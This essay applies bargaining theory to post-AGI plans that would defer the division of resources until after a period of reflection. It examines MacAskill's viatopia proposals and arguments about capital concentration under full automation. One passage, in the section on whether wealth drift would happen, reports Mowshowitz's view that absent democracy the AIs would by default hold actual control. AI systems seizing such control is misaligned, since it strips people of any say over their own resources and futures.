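# Holdings and Bargaining Power in a Founding After AGI: Can Distribution Be Left to Later Deliberation?

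## How holdings turn into bargaining power

In negotiations over a new order, deferral means agreeing on a framework now and leaving the division of resources to later deliberation. For example, two parties, A and B, live beside a large mineral field that neither has begun to mine. They agree today to keep the peace and to decide next year how to divide the field. Both have good reason to sign, since they benefit from peace at once without giving up any claim to the field. But each will come to next year's talks with whatever it has by then. If A has far more money, weapons and lawyers than B, A may well leave with more of the field, even though nothing in today's agreement entitles it to more.

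Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Proponents of some plans for the post-AGI period, when such systems are in wide use, expect very large new resources. They would have people agree on a few ground rules first and distribute the resources after a period of reflection, when everyone may judge better. A founding deliberation is a set of talks in which parties settle the basic rules of an order, including who owns what. A party's holdings are whatever it controls when those talks begin, such as wealth, land, computing power, arms, skills and legal title. Deferring distribution creates a circular problem because the talks are meant to settle holdings, but holdings shape each party's power in the talks.

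### Voice, threat and exit

Holdings can reach into a deliberation through three channels: voice, threat and exit.

Voice covers whatever helps a party make its case, including time, expertise, advocates and control of the agenda. Bargaining theory models the role of time. In a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a good. Each refusal delays the division, and both would rather have the good sooner. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of such games, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) conclude that "it always pays to be more patient". When offers follow each other quickly, the shares are inversely proportional to the parties' discount rates, the rates at which they mark down a gain for arriving later. So a party that marks down the future by 5% a year, facing one that marks it down by 15%, gets three quarters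 of the good. Patience is partly a matter of temperament, but a party that can live off its reserves can also wait longer than one that needs the money soon.

Control of the agenda can matter even more. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, each would have 10 without a deal, and only A may make proposals. B will accept any offer above 10, so A offers 11 and keeps 89. Binmore and colleagues leave such procedures out of their survey because they give all the bargaining power to the side that makes the offers. Real agenda control is rarely so complete, though whoever drafts the first text or pays for the secretariat has some of it. Money buys expertise and advocates more directly. After AGI, computing power might buy both, since AI systems could do the research and the drafting. That need not favour the rich, because a party that can afford a competent adviser for the first time may gain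 more than one that always had good lawyers.

A threat makes failure to reach a deal worse for the other side. A party can threaten to use arms, close a port or cut off a supply. Exit is the ability to leave the talks and do well enough elsewhere, by dealing with someone else or by acting alone. In practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* points out, only a fine line separates giving up one's rights under threat of violence from accepting bad terms under threat of extreme poverty. If B goes hungry without a deal, A's departure has much the same effect on what B will accept as a blockade would.

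### What a better fallback is worth

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) is the usual starting point for quantifying this. Nash considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect from the chance to bargain. The disagreement point is the payoff each gets if they reach no agreement. The cooperative surplus is everything they can have together beyond the sum of those payoffs.

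Nash laid down conditions that a solution should meet, rather than modelling the haggling itself. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain the same. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a wide range of options, they should still choose it after some of the other options have dropped out. The units of each person's utility (a numerical measure of preference) should not affect which deal is chosen. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to pick the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

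For a divisible good that both parties value in proportion to its amount, the rule becomes very simple. Let $S$ be the total and $d_A$ and $d_B$ the disagreement payoffs. However the parties split the surplus, their gains add up to $S - d_A - d_B$, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

$$x_A = d_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - d_A - d_B), \qquad x_B = d_B + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - d_A - d_B).$$

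Suppose the mineral field is worth 100 units, and that without an agreement A would end up with 40 and B with 10. The surplus is 50, each gains 25, and the division is 65 to 35. (The product of gains is 25 × 25 = 625. An equal split would give gains of 10 and 40, and a product of 400.) If both would end up with 10 without an agreement, the surplus is 80, each gains 40, and the division is 50 to 50. The field and what each party deserves are the same in both cases, so A's extra 15 units come entirely from its better fallback.

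Subtracting one formula from the other gives $x_A - x_B = d_A - d_B$, so the parties' final shares differ by exactly as much as their fallbacks do. When the resource is very large, the importance of this gap depends on whether the fallbacks grow with the resource. If the field is worth 1,000 units and the fallbacks stay at 40 and 10, the division is 515 to 485, and A's advantage has nearly vanished in relative terms. But if A could seize two fifths of the field whatever its size, and B one tenth, the fallbacks are 400 and 100 and the division is 650 to 350, just as lopsided as before. Much of the disagreement over whether post-AGI abundance would make starting positions unimportant seems to be about which of these cases applies. Abundance makes A's advantage relatively small if it is a comfortable income from elsewhere, but not if it is an ability to take a share of whatever there is.

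Two of Nash's simplifications leave out further ways that holdings can affect the outcome. His solution depends on attitudes to risk, and the formula above assumes that a unit is worth the same to a party however many it already has. Suppose instead that B values each additional unit less than the last, so that its utility is the square root of what it gets, while A's is still proportional. Even if both would get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule now gives A about 67 units and B about 33. Poor parties plausibly have preferences more like B's, because a small loss hurts them more.

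Nash also assumed that the two are equally skilled at bargaining, which leaves voice out of the model. If A's better advocates win it three fifths of the surplus instead of half, the 65 to 35 division becomes 70 to 30.

Real bargainers probably exploit a strong position less than the formula predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) ran an experiment in which subjects earned their disagreement payoffs instead of receiving them from the experimenters. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff exceeded half the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, a recurring puzzle in such experiments. So 65 to 35 may overstate how much a better fallback helps one of two people in a laboratory. It is much less clear whether governments or large firms, with professional negotiators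 and far more at stake, show the same restraint.

### Fixed fallbacks, chosen threats and outside options

So far the disagreement point has been outside the parties' control. In Nash's 1950 model, neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) drops that restriction and allows threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail. These two commitments determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there.

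Suppose that in the 40 and 10 case A can announce that if talks fail it will destroy B's 10 units, losing 5 of its own in the process. The disagreement point moves to 35 and 0, the surplus is now 65, and the division becomes 67.5 to 32.5. A gains 2.5 units from the threat, and if the threat works, A never loses the 5. In general, A gains from any threat that would make B lose more than A would. The better terms a party gets this way are its threat advantage.

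The weak point is A's commitment to its threat. Once talks have failed, A would be 5 units better off leaving B alone, and B knows that. Binmore and colleagues, following Thomas Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often bind themselves like this, and they count a threat only if the party would want to carry it out once talks failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Parties to a founding are closer to that situation, because they expect to live under the same order for a long time. This is a reason to take threat advantage seriously in a founding deliberation.

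An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the talks and dealing elsewhere or acting alone. In a game of alternating offers, it affects the division only if it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. Suppose two equally patient parties bargain over 100 units, making offers in quick succession, and either can walk out after refusing an offer. Without outside options, they split the units about evenly. If A has an outside option of 40, B can ignore A's threat to leave, because A would get about 50 by staying, and the split does not change. If A's outside option is 60, B has to offer A 60 to keep A from leaving, and B gets the other 40. Economists have often entered the outside option in Nash's formula as the disagreement payoff, which gives the wrong answer in this game. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton proved the result for alternating offers, and *An outside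 option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) reports that it predicted subjects' behaviour well compared with the conventional method.

The choice between the two readings makes a large difference to the result:

| What A and B could have without a deal | Division if these are disagreement payoffs | Division if these are outside options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 40 and 10 | 65 / 35 | 50 / 50 |
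| 60 and 10 | 75 / 25 | 60 / 40 |

Which column applies depends on what pushes the parties to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which the parties are impatient with one in which the talks may break down at any moment. Both lead to Nash's solution if the right disagreement point is used for each. If the talks may collapse for good, the disagreement point is what each party would have after the collapse, and the middle column applies. If the only pressure is time, the disagreement point is what each party receives while the talks continue. *Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia, 2017) calls these the "breakdown point" and the "deadlock point".

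This matters for deferral because deferring the division means a long period without agreement on it. If A starts mining while the talks continue and B cannot, A can tolerate a deadlock and has little reason to hurry. A would not have this advantage under a framework that lets nobody mine until the division is agreed. The interim rules for using a resource therefore help to set the terms of the later bargain, even if they seem minor beside the promise of peace.

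These results also depend on when a party can leave, and a small change in that timing can decide whether the option to leave affects the deal. In the game above, a party can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If a party can instead leave right after the other refuses its offer, as in quick dealings by telephone, "this is my final offer" is a credible threat in some equilibria but not in others.

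### Bargaining over bargaining power

In the examples so far, the parties divide the field once. In a founding, the things they divide often give them power in the next round. The political scientist James Fearon models this in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), where two states divide territory in successive periods. In each period one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so each agreement sets the disagreement point for the next. Fearon mentions negotiations over an electoral system as another possible case, since the system the parties choose will affect their strength in the legislature and so their later leverage.

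In the simplest version, a state's chance of victory equals its share of the territory. War then never happens, but each period the proposing state takes an extra slice of territory, just small enough that the other state would not gain by fighting over it. The slice is the other state's loss from war multiplied by $(1-\delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one. If that loss equals one period's enjoyment of all the territory, and $\delta$ is 0.9, the slice is 1% of the territory. Starting from an even division, the other state has lost all its territory after fifty periods. The problem is that the proposing state cannot bind itself to stop demanding more once it has grown stronger.

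Whether the starting distribution determines the final one depends on how sharply the odds of victory respond to territory. When a small gain in territory brings a large gain in the odds ("offense dominance"), whoever starts with more ends up with everything or nearly everything. When it brings a smaller gain ("defense dominance"), almost any start leads to the same stable division. For example, if ten more points of territory add only five points to the odds and the other numbers stay as before, Fearon's formula settles at 70 to 30 in favour of the proposing state, whether that state began with 20% or 80%. The remaining inequality comes from the power to propose.

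Legislatures that bargain over a budget every year, with last year's budget as the default if they fail to agree, pose a similar problem. Binmore and Eguia's review of that literature gives reason not to read too much into any one model. Theorists have constructed equilibria in which each year's proposer takes the whole budget and others in which everyone shares it equally, and a later result shows that almost any allocation can persist.

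### The circular argument

With these pieces the objection to deferral can take the form of an argument:

1. The parties put off the division at a time when their holdings are unequal and nobody has shown the inequality to be fair.
2. They bring those holdings, with whatever they have gained or lost in the meantime, to the founding deliberation.
3. Through voice, threat and exit, larger holdings give a party more power in the deliberation.
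4. A party with more power tends to get a larger share.
5. So the later division tends to favour whoever held more when the parties put it off, for reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of anyone's claim.

One could object that the starting inequality needs no defence, since A is entitled to bargain with wealth it acquired honestly. James Buchanan's contract theory, for example, starts from what people would hold without any law. Others doubt that the result is fair. If nothing constrains the situation from which people bargain, the outcome may follow what John Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage". Bargaining theory does not settle the matter, since it tries to predict which agreement people will reach and, according to Binmore and colleagues, has only peripheral relevance to which agreement is just.

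Even if the starting inequality is suspect, the models give little support to the strong claim that no deferral can be fair. For that claim to hold, holdings would have to turn into power, and power into shares, under every framework the parties could write. But outside options of 40 and 10 leave an even split even, fallbacks that stay small beside a large resource barely matter, and under defense dominance the effect of the starting distribution disappears. The strong claim would also count equally against dividing the field today, because A and B would be just as unequal. An objection to deferral in particular would need the further premise that waiting makes the inequality worse, or makes it matter more.

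The weak claim is that deferral is biased towards those who already hold more unless something offsets the bias. This seems right, or at least it is hard to find a model in which holding more weakens a party's position. The bias ranges from 2 or 3 units in 100, when the fallbacks are small and fixed, to nearly everything under offense dominance. So someone who defends a particular deferral has to identify something in its framework that equalises the fallbacks or keeps them from affecting the talks. A has to agree to this today, while A still holds more, and it has to stay in force until the talks are over.

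## The proposal to settle distribution after a period of reflection

The most developed recent case for deferral comes from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. He now works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain). His proposal grew out of an older idea, the long reflection. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which describes a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. It would wait until afterwards to decide on anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes estimates of how long the reflection would last, from "centuries (or more)",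 by the philosopher Toby Ord, to perhaps a million years, by MacAskill in 2018.

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposed a more general idea, viatopia, which he defines in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A society could aim for viatopia without knowing its final destination, just as people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up. A long reflection is one form that viatopia could take.

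A footnote in MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) gives a more exact definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. So a society with a 60% chance of such an outcome and a 40% chance of one worth nothing would qualify. The definition sets no condition on who holds what. A dictatorship could qualify if it were likely enough to end well, though MacAskill allows for moral views on which a future that began with a seizure of power could never be near-best. He wants power spread widely, mainly because he thinks this makes a good outcome more likely.

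MacAskill would start by securing the things that help a society whatever its aims. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants many futures to remain possible, better arguments to win out over time, and arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Society's final destination would stay open. If his advice on space is followed, the division of almost all the resources that anyone will ever use would also stay open, since these lie outside the solar system.

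### Reasons for waiting

MacAskill's main reason for waiting is moral uncertainty. People in every generation have been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found them obviously wrong. Distribution is an especially hard case. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the fifth of the *Better Futures* essays, he asks whether everyone should get an equal share of space resources and, if so, whether that includes future generations, digital people, and people who have no interest in owning a distant star system. He writes that he has no good answers, and anyone who divided these resources today would have to guess.

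Waiting should also give people better information. In a 2026 research note for Forethought, MacAskill considers writing substantive rules as soon as possible, which he calls the most compelling alternative to his plan. He still prefers to wait, because people could then deliberate with help from much better AI and see more clearly how events were likely to go, and more of them would take the subject seriously.

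AGI could let people enforce a commitment indefinitely, and whoever claims a star system first might keep it for good. A mistaken division could then be permanent, whereas people who postpone the division can still make it later. This argument for waiting works only if the parties' relative power does not change irreversibly in the meantime, and the circular argument gives reason to doubt that.

Waiting might also let people share more efficiently. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill described a trade between someone who cares about Earth's biosphere and a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible. If the first looks after nearby resources and the second takes other star systems, each might get 99.99% of what they would want if they controlled everything. They have to know what they value before they can make this trade, but they could make it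 after an equal division today if the shares were tradable, so it is a weak reason for delaying the division itself. MacAskill also expects much smaller gains from trade between groups that both want as many resources as possible for rival purposes.

Finally, people may agree on a procedure more easily than on an outcome. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, compared viatopia to founding a country, where people who disagree about the laws may still agree to hold a constitutional convention. MacAskill called this a great analogy. He recalled about 40 people debating in a room for three months in 1787 and agreeing on procedures for the United States. He admires them for locking in a method that left room for experiment, free debate and change, when they could have given absolute power to one person or family. He did not discuss the holdings and bargaining power of the delegates' states,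 though these affected which procedures the delegates could agree on.

### Objections to a long reflection

Hanson objects that people would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending this regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps forever. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, but he thinks that preventing practically irreversible change over many centuries is inconsistent with anything like the familiar world. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a related worry that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

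One reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that this is a dispute about values. Hanson does not aim at a future that is good by present human values, so a plan to reach one has little appeal for him. That may explain his attitude, but someone who shared all of MacAskill's values could still make the veto argument. The argument also bears on distribution, because a party that does well under the interim arrangements can use a veto to prolong them or demand a better share for agreeing to end them.

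MacAskill's answer is to make the wait much shorter. Superintelligence could think so quickly that reflection might take little calendar time. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests that once aligned human-level AI exists, the leading country should invite representatives of all countries to spend a month writing a constitution for the post-AGI world, including rules on space resources and AI rights. They could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, renegotiate, and continue like this for as long as they needed, whether months or thousands of years.

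This partly answers Hanson's objection, because the arrangement ends unless people choose to extend it. It also changes who benefits from a veto. If renewal needs broad consent, a party that would do well after a lapse can threaten to block renewal.

MacAskill acknowledges that a series of short steps can end badly. In the same post he describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can secure their power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He adds that the whole world could commit to some minimal norms that lead, step by step, to a much more thorough lock-in. The same circularity arises here over a longer period. He says a month-long convention would have to be well designed, but gives no other reason why it would lead to more reflection and not to more entrenchment.

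Wei Dai, who estimated that the long reflection would take thousands or millions of years, doubts that more time would be enough. Commenting on MacAskill's essay, he pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most seem to lack the cognitive capacity or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. If he is right, without such a breakthrough the parties would still disagree at the end of the period, and they would have to settle the division by bargaining or by a vote whose rules they had already bargained over.

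### Interim rules that already divide power

MacAskill's proposals on space come closest to addressing who holds resources during the period of reflection. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that seized resources in the solar system could therefore turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority and, according to Forethought's essay, could do so without military action. MacAskill expects the default to be "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs the resources first holds them indefinitely.

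He would like treaties, national rules or norms to delay large-scale extraction and settlement. Some of these could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement for any claim to resources beyond the solar system. But he thinks the world will probably not choose to delay.

The earlier mineral field example illustrates how much such a rule might matter. A got 650 of the field's 1,000 units when it could seize two fifths of the field if talks failed, but only 515 when it had just a small fixed income to fall back on. A ban on touching the field without an agreement would leave both parties with only their outside income if talks failed, and so would shift 135 units from A to B before anyone had discussed who deserves the field.

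The ban has this effect only if it still holds after the talks fail, and another of MacAskill's proposals could weaken it. He recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years or a certain amount of computation, unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson argued on similar grounds that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation.

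MacAskill's successful example is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations on definitive agreements started five years later. These came into force four years after that. He credits the temporary terms with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

He thinks temporary commitments are particularly suitable for decisions about space resources. But if a ban on seizing those resources simply expires, A can once again take its two fifths of the field, or more if it has grown stronger, and B loses at least the 135 units that the ban had given it. A treaty could avoid this by setting an expiry date for the interim institutions while keeping the ban in force until the parties agreed on a replacement. That would still work only if nobody was strong enough to ignore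 the ban.

MacAskill proposes measures against autocracy and dominance by one country, partly to prevent anyone from becoming that strong. He suggests buying military AI from several providers, having several branches of government oversee it, and making superintelligent advisers widely available to citizens.

For the balance of power between countries, he looks to the supply chain for AI chips, parts of which are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chips would become the bottleneck for AI progress and factories are slow to build, so these countries would have substantial bargaining power early on. He proposes that democratic allies of the United States add to this power by building data centres and the most advanced chip factories. The resulting distribution of power favours countries that already have a place in the industry or can afford to buy one.

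He says much less about wealth. David Mathers, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, noticed that it does not mention concentration of power or wealth. But MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he is "very pro distribution of power". He argued there that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflection, and that people with total power are less likely to reflect well. Inequality could therefore undermine the reflection as well as the bargaining that follows.

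Under the same essay, a commenter called Simon proposed that competitive markets, with taxes to correct their failures, could serve as viatopia. Ord replied that efficient markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is compatible with a great outcome for one person and misery for 8 billion. He added that markets might need a radical transfer of wealth beforehand to reach a good outcome. Simon agreed that redistribution was an important part of the answer. Deferring distribution until after a period of reflection would also postpone the decision about whether to make such a transfer.

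### Who would take part, and with what weight

MacAskill's 2026 statements differ on who should participate. He told 80,000 Hours that the questions of how widely to spread power, and whether AIs and future generations should have any, matter more than his current answers to them. In the bootstrapping post, he describes a month-long convention that would include representatives of all countries, but he doesn't say how their votes would be weighted.

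The research note for Forethought is the most specific. It concerns the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. A panel of experts would decide when this period had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month at that point and holding a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates "to provide input" if they verifiably paused and did not steal AI models or commit other aggressive acts. For reasons of political feasibility, the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", much as it wrote almost all of the United Nations Charter. MacAskill considered giving other countries more power, but thinks the loss of feasibility is a decisive reason not to push for it.

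He also addresses the objection that the treaties would have no force because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the country might choose to keep its promises, and that the treaties could include ways to enforce them, such as an agreement to develop AI further only through an international collaboration.

MacAskill tries to limit the American advantage by holding the convention early, while no country is far more powerful than all the others and conventional threats "still have force". His examples are stealing AI models or algorithmic insights, refusing to supply essential equipment, and nuclear retaliation. His plan therefore protects the other countries through their threat advantage, which does little for a country with no nuclear weapons, chip equipment or skilled hackers. Its delegates could argue well and still have no effective threat to make against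 countries that disagreed.

If AI power ended up with a coalition instead, membership would matter most. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), a summary of the interview, gives MacAskill's case for building superintelligence through a group of mainly democratic countries. He argues that any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, but five are unlikely to all do so, and that each has an interest in AI that would refuse to help with a coup in another. This is a good reason to prefer five countries to one, but it does little for countries outside the group.

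Even if power were widely spread, the compromises MacAskill hopes for would depend on what each group holds. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin described the groups as weighted by power or resources, and MacAskill reasoned on that basis. He guessed that people concerned about animals could end factory farming through trade, but might lack the bargaining power to end farming altogether.

Trade also rewards threats. Wiblin raised the case of someone who opens the worst possible factory farm to be paid to close it, and MacAskill called this kind of extortion his biggest worry about the scheme. He thinks designing a system that allows trade without rewarding extortion is a substantial project that still needs to be done.

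The month-long pause would apply only to frontier AI development. Delegates to the convention would have to decide, among much else, how to give people economic power once their labour is obsolete. Until they did, owners of capital could keep earning and buying. That may not matter much over one month, but each extension would give the parties' shares more time to diverge.

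## How shares drift apart while the parties deliberate

Postponing a division leaves the parties' relative bargaining power unchanged only if their holdings grow at the same rate in the meantime. If A's wealth triples during the talks while B's only doubles, B would have got a larger share by settling at the start. The circular argument counts against deferral in particular only if holdings grow at different rates. Two essays from 2025 give reasons to expect this, one for individual fortunes and the other for countries.

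### Why wages used to limit inequality

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or there is a shock such as a large war. He reasoned that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on what they save. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

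Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as tools, buildings and machines. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. So when owners buy more hammers, each hammer brings in less income, while the workers who use them earn more. As long as capital and labour complement each other in this way, the rich cannot increase their share of income just by accumulating capital.

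Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. If $\sigma$ is constant, doubling the capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by $2^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$. If capital starts with a third of all income, this doubling cuts its share to a fifth when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and raises it to 41% when $\sigma$ is 2. Capital's share rises with capital per worker only if $\sigma$ is above 1, and most estimates are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, and they note that capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

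### What full automation changes

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Robots can then do the work that there are too few people to do, so an extra robot stays useful however many there already are, and capital owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

Incomes would then become about as unequal as ownership. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The poorest half of Americans own about 1% of those shares. Much of their wealth is housing, and Trammell and Patel expect housing to gain little from automation.

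If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at some high level. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for illustration; the highest recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they expect saving rates and returns to differ, and then nothing stops the gap from widening. When almost all income comes from investments, anyone who persistently saves more than others eventually joins the richest.

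Returns differ because some investments are open only to large investors, especially young private firms when they are growing fastest. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Much of these firms' value lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess, so small investors will not pay as much for them as large investors who can investigate. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making these firms easier to value or by pooling small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that AI would close it.

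Inheritance would matter more as well. Today young people build wealth by saving from their wages, and some founders of new companies overtake old fortunes. Neither would be possible once machines do the work and run the companies. A person's wealth would then depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Heirs have often squandered fortunes, which has limited how long families stay rich. Trammell and Patel expect owners to guard against this with trusts that their descendants cannot spend quickly.

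Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and know-how made their underused labour more productive. If labour no longer limits production, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn around 5% of world income.

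Labour is also a holding, because people whose work others need can threaten to withhold it. Full automation would remove that threat even if nobody's wealth changed.

### What twenty years of delay could cost

The effect on a deferred bargain is easiest to see with made-up numbers, which are an illustration and not a forecast by Trammell and Patel. Suppose A holds 60% of all wealth and B holds 40%. A's holdings grow at 12% a year and B's at 8%. After 20 years A's have grown about 9.6-fold and B's about 4.7-fold, so A's share is

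$$\frac{60 \times 1.12^{20}}{60 \times 1.12^{20} + 40 \times 1.08^{20}} \approx 76\%.$$

Suppose also that if talks fail, the parties scramble for the undivided resource. The scramble wastes half of it, and they split the rest in proportion to their holdings. If the resource is 100 units, each party's disagreement payoff is half its percentage share of total wealth, or 30 and 20 units at the start. Under Nash's rule, each also gets half of the 50-unit surplus from agreeing.

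| Length of delay | Shares of wealth | Division of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 40 | 55 / 45 |
| 5 years | 64 / 36 | 57 / 43 |
| 20 years | 76 / 24 | 63 / 37 |
| 50 years | 90 / 10 | 70 / 30 |

A 20-year delay reduces B's share by about 8 units, while a one-month delay barely changes it. However long the talks last, B's share never falls below 25, because A still needs B's agreement to avoid the wasteful scramble. If the scramble wasted less, this minimum would be lower. If the payoffs from the scramble were outside options, neither would ever exceed 50, and the division would stay even throughout.

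How far shares drift depends less on calendar time than on how much growth occurs in that time. If A's wealth grew by 60% a year and all other wealth by 40%, A would hold 76% of the total after five and a half years. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, so shares could drift far in a period that seems short by the standards of past constitution-making.

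### Whether the drift would happen

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he describes two ways it could reach that level. Either machines replace people so perfectly that humans have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital grows without limit while wages stay above zero. Capital can grow without limit only if one more machine would earn enough to cover depreciation and compensate savers for waiting, however many machines already exist.

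But rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, new capital has to earn 33% a year indefinitely. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that this misses the point of a scenario in which machines have already replaced labour completely. The disagreement matters less for a deferred bargain than it might seem. Even if the economy stopped accumulating capital, A could still own more of it each year. Wages would give B something to live on while it waits. But concentrated capital would still bring concentrated political and military power, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, even if capital earned a modest share of income.

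Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from the essay's premises, but lists the premises it leaves unstated. One is that people will respect private property claims indefinitely and at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies, which he considers unwise to expect. He thinks a working democracy would probably tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. Without democracy, he thinks, whoever held actual control would decide who kept what, and by default that would be the AIs.

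A founding framework could use this point, since the framework helps determine which claims people will enforce. The parties could agree in advance that wealth gained during the talks gives nobody a stronger claim to the undivided resource. That would answer a claim based on legal title, but it would do much less to weaken A's threats or its ability to walk away, because factories and weapons work whether or not B recognises A's title to them.

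Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being necessary for production, and that destructive ability may remain widespread after people's work has lost its value. They suggest that societies could keep enough of this power in many hands to give everyone a say in the laws. Mowshowitz sides with the researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects people's share of useful capability for violence to shrink to nothing along with their share of capital. If Kulveit is right, B loses its ability to make threats as well as its relative wealth during a long delay.

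### Taxes that could slow it

Trammell and Patel's main proposed remedy is a high, strongly progressive worldwide tax on capital. The rate has to rise with wealth because under a flat tax the largest savers would still pull ahead. The tax also has to reach every country because owners can move their investment. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes, that country will hold twice as much of their capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, but after a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel would also tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, since people seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves.

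Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital for as long as wages matter. Savers who want a certain after-tax return would save less until the pre-tax return rose enough to provide it, which would mean fewer machines and lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still choose not to build it. Mowshowitz finds the objection puzzling, because a government could pay the tax proceeds to the workers. Any founding deliberation held soon after AGI would probably fall in the period that worries Albrecht, when many people still live on wages.

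Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes would still work at each stage. They favour taxing consumption, which doesn't discourage saving, while people remain the main consumers. In their model, a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on initial capital. For example, a 25% consumption tax matches a 20% tax on each. Later, AI systems might absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumption, and governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%.

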